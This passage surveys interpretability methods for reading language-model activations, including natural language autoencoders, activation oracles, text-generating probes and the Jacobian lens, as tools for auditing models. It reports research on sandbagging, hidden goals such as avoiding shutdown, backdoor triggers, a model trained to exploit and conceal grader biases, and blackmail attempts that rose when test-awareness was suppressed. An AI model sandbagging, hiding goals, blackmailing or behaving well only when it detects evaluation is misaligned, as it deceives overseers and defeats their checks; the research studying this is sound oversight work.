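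The reward comes with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. A change of wording therefore has to improve the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. No term in the loss measures readability, so the penalty and the warm start keep the explanations readable.

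Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied a logarithm to the reward because a few very long activations in Google's Gemma-3-27B were producing huge errors. Scaling every activation to length 1 has since made the logarithm unnecessary. In informal tests, training without it was slower but produced substantially better written explanations at the same FVE.

### How good the reconstructions are

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. These results come from NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each trained on one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The NLA for Gemma-3-27B went from 0.38 to 0.71. Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reaches 0.752 on the kind of text it trained on, according to its model card, *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*.

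FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. Going from 2,000 steps to 4,000 would raise it about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

A higher FVE matters only if the explanations also become more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five tasks where they could expect the activation to contain certain information, and scores on all five improved during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% in Opus 4.6's accuracy on a classification task. Across models, a higher FVE didn't go with better scores. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but the best scores on four of the five tasks. However, the target models differ so much that this comparison is weak evidence about FVE itself.

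Bazzani and Mossing tracked more tasks during training, using Qwen3-8B. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, some continued to rise, such as the rate at which explanations revealed a secret word that the target model was hiding. Others fell even though the reconstructions were still improving, including scores for telling from an excerpt's activations when its author was writing and for finding signs of how the model had solved a maths problem without writing out the steps. Bazzani and Mossing think that such information may contribute too little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with information that contributes more.

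FVE weights information by how much of the activation vector it accounts for, which may have little to do with how much it matters to an auditor. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 could omit a model's suspicion that it is being tested if that suspicion takes up only a small part of the activation. Longer training won't fix this, because the problem is in the objective.

Changing the input helped more. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, along with a weighted average of activations at earlier tokens, while the reconstructor still had to rebuild a single activation from layer 24. They ended training with a short period in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The resulting NLA beat the standard one on most of their tests. When they rewarded true claims from the start, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

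### Unreadable codes and copied text

Two language models that train together for a shared score could easily settle on a solution that is useless to people. The verbalizer might develop a code that only the reconstructor can interpret. Or it might copy out the text that the target model was processing, and the reconstructor, which is a copy of the target, could then recompute the activation from that text.

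The first of these happened in early experiments, where some runs without a warm start produced garbled text while their FVE went up. With a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code, and rewording the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. They credit the warm start, since training begins from coherent English and a model already has some ability to describe its own activations. But writing quality still fell steadily during training, and they think enough further training would probably produce a code.

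Some explanations copy sentences from the input word for word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbalizer can't copy the whole input, because explanations are under 500 tokens long and the activations come from longer texts. They suggest that, within that limit, describing the model's internal processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting does.

The length limit offers less protection than it seems to, because the activation at the end of a text depends so heavily on the text just before it. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. That is within the range of the Claude NLAs, although FVEs from different models aren't strictly comparable. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* provides similar evidence. An NLA whose warm start used only the last paragraph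 of each summary, which describes the end of the passage, reached 0.67.

So a verbalizer could get most of the available score by quoting a dozen tokens. The standard verbalizer doesn't seem to do this. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, its explanations shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the text. A version that received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens averaged 11.2 and had an FVE of about 0.8. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider the copying a major issue at present, because this version did about as well as the standard NLA on their other tests.

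Šekrst and Geld object to the criterion itself. They argue that a successful reconstruction only shows that the explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, and a sentence can do that without describing the activation correctly. For example, the last 12 tokens of a text do much to identify the activation, but an auditor learns nothing from them that wasn't already in the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their objective doesn't require explanations to be true. They defend NLAs on the grounds that, from this starting point, training has mostly led to informative explanations. That claim describes what happened in their runs, and the loss doesn't guarantee it.

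### The Consistency Lens and cycle-consistent oracles

Kit Fraser-Taliente came up with the original NLA method while on a fellowship at Anthropic. In 2023, the AI safety researchers Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar pair of models, which they called a Consistency Lens. Roger later advised the NLA project in its early stages.

Slava Chalnev built a version independently and described the first results in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. The name comes from a method used in translation. A sentence translated into another language and back should keep about the same meaning, and this can be checked without a correct translation. Chalnev's reader takes activations from the middle layer of Qwen3-8B and describes each in up to 128 tokens. Chalnev trained it with GRPO and a KL penalty, as in NLAs, but the warm start used about 50,000 examples of LatentQA questions and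 of predicting nearby tokens instead of summaries.

The reconstructions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the originals and could be used to pick out the right activation from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Yet Chalnev concluded that the descriptions were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. In a story where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description at the word "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. This fits Šekrst and Geld's objection, since a description can be wrong about the person and the objects and still distinguish one activation from 999 others.

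Chalnev also compared the descriptions with linear probes on six yes/no tasks. A language model had to answer each question from the description alone. The model came close to the probe at telling sports news from other news (91.5% against 94.2%) and past tense from other tenses (94.5% against 97.5%), but was well behind at identifying the gender of the person in a biography (61.3% against 81.0%). On identifying the language of a text, it scored 50.7%, about chance, while the probe scored 99.5%. Adding text in other languages to the training data raised the 50.7% to 78.5%.

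A probe has an advantage here because it trains on labelled examples of the test question. The reader's failures at arithmetic are harder to explain this way. Given the activation just before the answer to a sum, the reader never produced a correct two-digit answer in 50 attempts, and it tended to give numbers such as 5, 10 or 12 whatever the sum was. A probe at the same position identified the first digit every time, so the activation contained information that the reader failed to extract.

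It isn't clear how far these findings apply to Anthropic's NLAs. Chalnev's model is much smaller than Claude, the training was short, and the warm start taught the reader to predict nearby tokens, which is close to the guessing that Chalnev complains about. Chalnev suspects that the starting point matters a lot, because the reconstructor learns to work from whatever the reader writes at first, whether descriptions or guesses at the original text, and training then reinforces it. The experiment with false summaries supports this, because its explanations also kept the character of the warm start while the reconstructions improved.

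Chalnev hopes to weaken the incentive to guess by replacing the reconstructor with a different kind of model. A reconstructor based on the target processes a good guess at the text much as the target processed the text itself, so guessing helps it rebuild the activation. Chalnev hasn't worked out a solution and isn't sure this change would help.

### Models that translate in both directions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues regard NLAs as an early example of what they call activation language models, which would translate freely between text and activations. The verbalizer would train on many tasks besides reconstruction, which might include answering questions about an activation, inferring facts about the user, or predicting the effect of copying an activation from one run into another. The reconstructor would learn to turn a written description into a steering vector or a probe. In the most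 ambitious version, researchers would study a model's internals mostly by questioning such a system, which would predict the results of experiments without running them.

There is some evidence that the skills carry over. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned Opus 4.6 verbalizers from four stages of training on LatentQA questions to make activation oracles. All of them did better than a copy of Opus fine-tuned on the questions without verbalizer training. But verbalizers with more reinforcement learning didn't always make better oracles, and sometimes the one that had completed only its warm start did best. Training on the past lens task, which is to reproduce the preceding text, often gave equally good results with less computing. Bauer and colleagues had hoped for more from NLAs as a starting point. However, on one test, oracles that had trained on two million or more past lens examples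 ignored the question and tried to reproduce the text.

NLAs also seem to work on close relatives of the model they were trained on. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports little loss of FVE when an NLA for one model explains the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions of that model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had the same impression from using early versions of Claude but did not test it carefully.

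Researchers have also tested translation from text to activations by editing explanations. They changed the rabbit in the couplet's explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the two vectors to steer Opus 4.6. This worked about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus's rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning of the rhyme. Using a general text-to-activation tool would therefore require knowing which layer to write to, as well as what to write.

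## The view that readers should be trained only on claims an experiment can check

Anyone who has a model's weights can answer many questions about it by running it. If a reader claims that a hint in the prompt decided the model's answer, a researcher can delete the hint, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Some researchers want to train readers on such claims. An activation oracle learns from answers that come from a text, and the activation may not contain them. An NLA's verbalizer learns from the score of a second trained model, which can reward false statements. An experiment's result doesn't depend on anyone's guess about what an activation contains, and an auditor can repeat the experiment later to check what the reader wrote.

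Training a reader for questions that an experiment can answer can still be useful, because experiments take compute and someone has to think of them first. A reader trained on the results of many experiments could predict the results of some new ones before anyone runs them, and help researchers choose which others to run.

### Learning to predict experiments

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) fine-tunes models to answer three kinds of question about a target model.

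In the first task, the reader receives an SAE feature's direction in place of a word's vector and has to write a label describing what the feature responds to. The target was Llama-3.1-8B, with about 131,000 features for each layer, and the training labels came from Neuronpedia, an online library of feature descriptions. This task fits the principle least well, because an automated procedure wrote the labels and some are wrong. An experiment can only score them, using the kind of simulation test that OpenAI used for neurons. The library's labels scored 0.433, and the trained reader's labels did slightly better, at 0.451.

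The second is what happens when researchers copy an activation from one run into another. For example, the target processes "Paris is the capital of", and the researchers replace its activations at one token and one block of layers with those from "Rome is the capital of". The reader receives the sentence, the location and the copied vector, and has to predict whether the target's next word will change and, if so, to what. The researchers find the right answer by doing the replacement, and they chose the examples so that the word changes in about half of them.

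The third is which part of the input matters. The target gets a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end, and the trained model predicts how the target's answer would differ without the hint. Earlier research found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

Training raised the rate at which Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of copying an activation into its own run from 5% to 64%. On the hint questions, its accuracy rose from 9% to 83%. The untrained model almost never predicted that the hint would matter.

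The hint task involves no activations, though. A copy of Qwen that receives the question could work out how Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself. That would still be useful to an auditor, but it is closer to predicting behaviour than to reading activations.

### A model against other models as its explainer

Li and colleagues asked whether a model has privileged access, meaning that it learns to explain itself better than another model learns to explain it. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on features left out of training. They also tested them on whole activations and on differences between the activations for two similar sentences, two kinds of vector the models had never been trained on.

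| Model writing the descriptions | SAE features | Whole activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matched | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, unmatched | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
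| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

The SAE column shows a language model's rating, out of 100, of how similar each description is to the library's label. The other columns have no labels to compare with, so they show simulation scores multiplied by 100.

Llama-3.1-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as the target but explained it less well. Its vectors are longer, so it needs a learned linear map to convert the target's activations into its own format. In the "unmatched" row, this map started from random numbers. In the "matched" row, the researchers first trained it to turn the target's activations into the larger model's activations for the same text, which raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Across the models, those with activations more like the target's explained it better.

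"Privileged access" is a slightly misleading name for this advantage, because Llama-3-8B, the previous version of the target, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. The advantage seems to come from having activations in a compatible format, which a closely related model also has. This doesn't settle whether a model's account of itself is trustworthy, but it is a practical problem for anyone who would rather use an unrelated model as the reader. On whole activations, Qwen3-8B did much worse after training than an untrained copy of the target, although the untrained copy had an easier test because only the best of its five attempts counted.

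Li and colleagues also argue that self-explanation needs little data. With 1,024 features per layer, or about 32,000 in all, Llama reached 71% of its final score on SAE features, compared with 35% for Qwen. On whole activations, Llama reached 89% of its final score, but that is about 44 points, and the untrained copy already scored 43.3.

### Writing text that activates a direction

A reader can also answer with an example instead of a description. The labelling methods that OpenAI and others developed take their examples from a corpus, which may not contain any passage that strongly activates a given direction. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such passages, which they call a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). Jiahai Feng and Euan Ong of Anthropic supervised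 the project.

The MAEM receives a direction v and writes a text x. The target model then processes x in the ordinary way, and the score is the best match between v and the target's activation at any token:

s(v, x) = max over tokens t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

The MAEM starts as a copy of the target, Qwen3.6-27B. It first learns from pairs of directions and texts, such as an activation and the words that came before it. Reinforcement learning then trains it with the score as the reward, on an even mix of activations and SAE directions. This reward comes from the frozen target, unlike an NLA's, so a high score means the text produces an activation close to v. An auditor can confirm this by running the target once on the text.

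On activations left out of training, a single MAEM text had an average cosine of 0.80 with the activation, after subtracting what all activations share. The best of 64 MAEM texts reached 0.87. The best passage from a corpus of 10 million tokens reached 0.60, and NLA explanations scored between 0.64 and 0.74. But the NLA is meant to describe the activation, so this test suits the MAEM better. The corpus was also fairly small, and its score rose by about 0.025 each time its size doubled. At that rate, it would need around eight doublings, to some 2.5 billion tokens, to match a single MAEM text.

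The MAEM also did well on SAE features it had not trained on. The researchers gave it 512 directions from a separate SAE and had it write eight texts for each. For 89% of the features, the best of the eight texts activated the feature, and for about 30% it did so more strongly than anything in the corpus. Writing more texts helped little, and 6.5% of the features did not activate even after 64 attempts. The MAEM failed mostly on rare features and ones that depend on position. It failed on 29% of features for lists and tables but only 0.1% of features for topics.

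Texts that activate these features exist, because a language model that saw passages from the corpus could write them. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a single direction doesn't carry enough information about where its feature fires. If so, NLAs and activation oracles should struggle with the same features, but the researchers haven't tested this.

### From examples to meanings

A high score shows that a text activates a direction, but someone still has to work out what the text and the direction have in common. De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested this step with steering vectors for 334 known concepts. A language model read eight MAEM texts and chose the concept from ten options. It was right 95.8% of the time, about the same as with NLA explanations (92.8%) and far better than with corpus passages (61.4%). With only one MAEM text, it was right 93.7% of the time.

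A rough idea of the topic may be enough to pick the right answer from ten options. The MAEM did less well on open-ended tests. In one, the target read a short passage that suggested a concept without naming it, such as a passage about a telegram, a ration book and a missing photograph that suggested war. At least one of eight MAEM texts named the concept in 28.4% of cases, compared with 48.0% for NLA explanations, which were about four times as long. In another test, the target had to work out an unstated fact, such as which animal's name rhymes with "chair", to answer a question. The MAEM named the fact in 50.0% of cases and the NLA in 81.5%. When a language model judged the answers and corrected for lucky matches, there was no statistically significant difference between the two methods on the unstated concepts, but the NLA still did better on the unstated facts.

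The MAEM's texts can also show too narrow a range of what activates a feature. When a language model wrote labels for SAE features based on MAEM texts, the labels matched only 38% of the other passages that activate the feature, compared with 71% for labels based on corpus passages. The reward favours the single best text, so the MAEM tends to write similar ones. If a feature fires on every kind of legal document, eight texts about leases would all pass the check but wrongly suggest that the feature is specific to leases.

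The researchers also trained small backdoors into the target model. Each backdoor made the model produce certain words after a trigger, using one direction to detect the trigger and another to write the response. When the trigger was a topic such as Norway, 85% of MAEM texts for the writing direction included a word from the hidden response, and 69% of those for the detecting direction named the topic. When the trigger was a three-digit code, none of the MAEM texts included the code and corpus search found it 5% of the time, so an auditor looking for a password would have learned little from either method.

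### Plugging a description back in

A description can also pass an experimental check if it is of a kind that should change the model's behaviour. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They trained only the word's vector, using examples where "Give me a [new word] answer" precedes a certain kind of reply, such as a one-sentence answer or a wrong one. Then they asked the model what the word meant.

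The model had not been trained to describe the word, so it could have made up its answer. To check, the researchers used what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own description of it and measured how far the replies moved from normal behaviour towards the training examples. No change counts as 0%, and matching the examples counts as 100%.

Across seven concepts, the new words averaged 92%, long descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonym for each concept only 39%. The long descriptions benefited from a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which wrote them from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. They also didn't work for every concept. For a word that made the model overuse "like", the description scored 32%, compared with 103% for the word itself.

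One synonym showed a weakness of the test. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples, even though the synonym had looked like a mistake. The same request also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Hewitt's blog post *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* says that "lack" captures the terse tone of the trained replies better than "single-sentence" does.

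So "lack" counts as a good description in the experiment even though it is a bad one for a person. The test measures whether a description has the right effect on a language model, not whether it is true, so a private code between models could also pass. The long descriptions mostly read sensibly, but the test doesn't require them to. Hewitt also says that no one has worked out when models can describe what they have learned in this way.

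### Oversight questions as programs

The most ambitious version of this view comes from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a single oversight model on the results of a vast number of experiments on a target model, much as language models train on large amounts of text. Each experiment is a Python program that can prompt, fine-tune or steer the target and record its replies or activations. The program prints results, and the oversight model learns to predict some of these results from the code and the remaining results.

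Steinhardt illustrates this with sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability when it thinks it is under test. The program works as follows:

1. It starts with a description of some tasks, such as "moderate-difficulty coding tasks".
2. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit the description.
3. The target does each task twice, once as written and once with the label "[SAFETY EVAL]" in front.
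4. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
5. The program subtracts the average rating with the label from the average without it, and prints whether the gap is more than 1.5.
6. It prints the description of the tasks.

The program computes the gap from the description, but an auditor needs to go the other way and ask which tasks make the target sandbag. This is why the description comes last. A model that predicts text in order will first read that the gap is more than 1.5 and then have to predict a description that could have led to it. In the language of probability, it learns

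P(description | gap > 1.5) ∝ P(gap > 1.5 | description) × P(description)

The last term, how common the description was in training, affects the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target sandbags on 80% of task sets about hacking, but these make up 1% of the training descriptions. Suppose also that ordinary coding tasks make up 50% and show a gap 2% of the time by chance. The products are 0.008 and 0.010, so the model would propose coding tasks more often than hacking. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* acknowledges that an unnatural mix of inputs could lead to poor inferences.

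Steinhardt writes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because running the program gives the true result. That is true of the printed output, but "the target sandbags" is an interpretation of it. If Qwen3-32B rates shorter replies lower, and the label makes the target more concise, the program will print a gap that has nothing to do with hidden ability. If the target can tell that all the tasks are tests, it may underperform both with and without the label, and the program will print no gap.

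Transluce plans to have an AI assistant turn about 10,000 machine-learning papers into 100,000 programs and run each program on about 10,000 inputs. This would give a billion examples, or about a trillion tokens. The programs don't have to reproduce the papers' experiments faithfully, because the results come from running the code itself. Transluce would start with single tasks and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then check that training on many tasks improves performance on each before scaling up.

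For rare behaviours, a further stage of reinforcement learning would let the oversight model try several proposals before giving an answer. If the behaviour is something the target does in a reply, the reward for a set of proposals Q would be the average of

log P(prompt) + log P(reply | prompt) − log Q(prompt, reply) + λ · verdict

The first term favours prompts that look like ordinary text, the second favours replies that the target is likely to give, and the third favours variety. The last term is a judge's verdict on whether the behaviour occurred, weighted by λ. In a hypothetical example, the oversight model has to find prompts that make the target switch from English to another language without being asked. Requesting Spanish fails because the switch isn't spontaneous. A better prompt is a question about how "saudade" differs from missing someone.

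The finished assistant would turn a question into a program, propose inputs that show the behaviour, and leave a person to run the code. If the assistant invents a case of sandbagging, running the program will expose the error by showing no gap in performance. But if the assistant proposes nothing, there is no program to run, and the auditor can't tell whether the target is sound or the search failed.

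Transluce's *Research* page says the lab is now training such models. Since the plan appeared in July 2026, the lab has published studies of how performance scales at making a model produce an exact string and, separately, at predicting the effects of fine-tuning. The plan's central bet is that training on many kinds of experiment will give one model that can handle new kinds.

### Goals, beliefs and intent

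The main objection is that the claims an experiment can easily check may not include the ones that matter most. One run can show that a text activates a direction or that a hint changed an answer, but not that a model wants to avoid being replaced. The MAEM results give a small example. The MAEM's texts named a topic 23.8% of the time when a prompt told the target to focus on it while processing an unrelated sentence, and 57.1% of the time when the prompt merely told the target to mention it. The texts passed the experimental check in both cases, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues think that the MAEM may pick up whatever the prompt makes prominent rather than what the target is aiming at.

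Steinhardt answers with what the plan calls the oversight-as-inference hypothesis, which holds that every well-defined question about a model can be written as a program whose outputs someone wants to predict. This includes questions about goals and beliefs because, on this view, a goal that never affected anything the model did or computed would not be worth worrying about. Transluce gives a program for hidden objectives. It takes a possible goal and a type of task, has the target do several such tasks, and asks a judge whether the replies work towards the goal. It also asks the target directly whether it is pursuing the goal. If most replies advance the goal and most answers deny it, the program counts the goal as hidden. The oversight model has to find goals and tasks for which this happens, such as the goal of avoiding shutdown and a routine maintenance request that would replace the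 model.

A similar program tests the target's beliefs about the user. It gives the target one conversation with incidental clues that the user is, say, a journalist, and another with clues that the user is an AI engineer. It then adds neutral follow-up messages and asks a judge what profession the replies imply the user has.

These programs do make vague questions testable, and an auditor who disagrees with a definition can change the code. But they leave the hard part to a judge, a language model that sees only the reply. Deciding whether a reply "works to bring about" a goal is close to deciding whether the model intended it. A careless model that breaks its own replacement script and honestly denies any motive could get the same result as a scheming one. The hypothesis is also hard to refute as it stands, because if no one can write a program for a question about intent, defenders can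 say that the question wasn't well defined.

An adversarial target makes this worse. In the online discussion of *Oversight Assistants: Turning Compute into Understanding*, an earlier Transluce post, a commenter pointed out that a target could learn to deceive its overseer as it becomes more capable, even if the overseer is superhuman at grading outputs. Programs that only compare replies are vulnerable because a target that recognises the experiment can behave well throughout it. Steinhardt's programs can also read activations, which are harder for the target to control, but then someone has to establish what the activations mean. One of the plan's examples does this by finding texts that activate a direction and asking a judge whether they share a concept, so it has the same gap between example and meaning as the MAEM.

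The other possible reply is that a reader could train on claims that experiments can check and then answer questions that experiments can't check. There is some evidence that such training carries over. The readers that Li and colleagues trained on SAE features scored 49.7 on whole activations, compared with 43.3 for the untrained copy, and the MAEM could interpret steering vectors without having trained on any. In both cases, though, the researchers knew about the transfer only because they could also check the new answers. For questions about goals, the nearest equivalent is a model organism, because the people who trained it know what goal they tried to give it.

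## The view that the reading tool must itself be understandable

Experiments can check a reader's claims, but only one at a time, and the reader is itself a language model whose workings nobody can follow. Some researchers would rather start with a tool simple enough to need less checking, even if its output is cruder than a paragraph of English.

A probe is the clearest example, because anyone can see from its weights how much each number in an activation contributed to the score. A reader passes the activation through dozens of layers and can draw on everything the model learned in training, so when it writes that the user is Irish, it may have inferred this itself rather than read it from the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their own verbalizer is a black box and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to an explanation. Their main worry is that it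 could describe structure that isn't there, which they presume SAEs and probes have less capacity to do.

### The Jacobian lens

A probe detects only the property it was built for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a linear tool that covers a model's whole vocabulary. The lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words, using only one matrix per layer.

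It improves on the logit lens, which treats an activation from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer. Early layers use a different format, so there the logit lens mostly gives nonsense. The Jacobian lens derives the conversion from the model's own calculations:

1. The researchers run the model on a passage and record the residual stream at every layer and token.
2. They use calculus to find how a tiny change to the activation at layer ℓ and token t would change the final-layer vector at that token and at each later one. The result is a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. In GPT-2 small, it would have 768 rows and 768 columns.
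3. They average these tables over token positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, which gives one matrix for the layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

4. To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step, in which the unembedding matrix W_U gives every token a score:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The averaging in step 3 matters because the effect of an activation depends on the text around it. In a question about legs, a representation of a spider pushes the model towards "eight". In most other texts it doesn't, so the average mainly keeps the model's tendency to say "spider" at some point.

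An older tool, the tuned lens, also uses a linear map for each layer, but its designers trained the map to match the model's final prediction. Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on a question where the model had to think of Mars before answering "red". At successive layers, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. So a linear map can skip to a likely answer if its training rewards that, and the Jacobian lens's advantage comes from how the researchers calculate it as well as from its simplicity.

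### Words the model is ready to say

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the lens, which makes causal tests easy. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping produced the answer for the substituted concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

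The lens also picks up things that a model might not mention unprompted. In a test that gives Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the team removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model's written reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13.

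Another target was a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that graded its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even for ordinary requests, such as one for a banana bread recipe. They never appeared for a version without the hidden objective. The team found neither word when it applied the logit lens to the model with the objective. But the researchers knew which two words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have seen them in a list with "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and would have had to guess what they meant together.

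### The other nine-tenths of the activation

In the middle layers, about 25 word directions are typically active at once. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space component" for the part of an activation that such a small set can account for. This component never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

This small component has a large effect on what the model can report. The team split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space component, which accounted for a median of 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then told the model to think of, for example, a sport, and substituted another sport using one part or the other, scaled to the same size. Substituting the J-space component put the new sport among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for the remainder.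 On two-step questions like the one about spiders, substituting the J-space component changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the team stopped the J-space component from changing in response.

An NLA could therefore rebuild 70% of the variance and still leave out the J-space component entirely.

A model can use information in routine work without passing it through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet continue a passage whose lines were all about the same length. The model had to keep track of line length to break its own lines in the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and exchanging any counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When they asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same exchange changed the answer from 46 to 65. In another test, they exchanged "Spanish"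 for "French". Asked for an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model then named Victor Hugo, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough.

What lies outside the J-space may still be describable in words. The J-space contains what the target model is ready to output, and another model may be able to describe much more. SAE features outside it mostly concern syntax and bookkeeping, which people can describe in English. Activations rebuilt from NLA explanations typically recover 60–80% of the variance. This isn't strictly comparable with the figure for the J-space, but it is so much higher that the explanations must carry information from outside the J-space, though they may not describe it accurately.

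Some ideas may be missing from the output because the lens can't show them. It has directions only for single tokens, so the idea of a prompt injection appears as "prompt" and "injection", and an idea without a short name may not appear at all. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the output is mostly noise, and the team can't tell whether this is because those layers hold nothing the model could report or because the lens can't read them.

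In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* from a successor, the J++ lens. Some token positions produce noisy derivatives that distort the average. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly serve to discard the bad ones. It also filters out spurious words and uses a different method of tracing effects backwards, taken from another variant, the R-lens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. The final tool is still one matrix per layer, but the learned weights make it depend slightly more on training than the original does.

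### Information stored nonlinearly

A simple tool is reliable only if the network stores information in a simple way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a model do a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Neither result would be possible if a direction always stood for one concept and its length for the concept's intensity. The experiments show that a readable direction can have effects you wouldn't predict from its label. They don't show that the directions a model normally uses behave this way, because Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties.

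Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also defend readers, arguing that a language model could in principle recover information that probes and SAEs may miss because it isn't stored linearly. For example, suppose two numbers in an activation, a and b, are each either 1 or −1, and the target model's behaviour depends on whether they match. A probe would need weights that make w₁a + w₂b + c positive for both matching pairs and negative for both mismatched pairs. That is impossible, because the scores for the two matching pairs add up to 2c, and so do the scores for the two mismatched pairs. A reader could learn to multiply a by b.

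But the capacity that lets a reader find such information also lets it make things up. If a reader reports that the numbers match, it may have recovered a fact that the target uses or worked out one that the target never computed. Inspecting the activation can't distinguish these cases, since a and b are the same in both. Distinguishing them would require testing whether the target's later layers respond to the match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no example of a reader recovering information that linear tools had missed, so this advantage remains a possibility.

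### What a description may leave out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that some information may be impossible to verbalize. Their example is a backdoored model that can't state its own trigger, even though other techniques can detect the trigger. They are uncertain whether an NLA would find such a trigger, but they say this problem doesn't seem to have held back their audits so far.

Results from other readers support the concern. The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained recovered none of 100 secret codes, and the MAEM never wrote a three-digit trigger. A three-digit code is easy to put into words, so the difficulty seems to be extracting it from the activations. A trigger that isn't in the prompt may leave no trace in the activations, and a direction that detects it may not carry enough information to reconstruct it. In these cases, a reader with a better vocabulary wouldn't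 help.

The geometry of representations is a different problem. Hewitt mentions earlier work that found models arrange the days of the week in a ring. An NLA could correctly describe one activation as "Tuesday" and another as "Wednesday" without revealing the ring, because the ring is a relation between several activations and the verbalizer receives only one. People can describe the ring in a sentence, but only after comparing the vectors.

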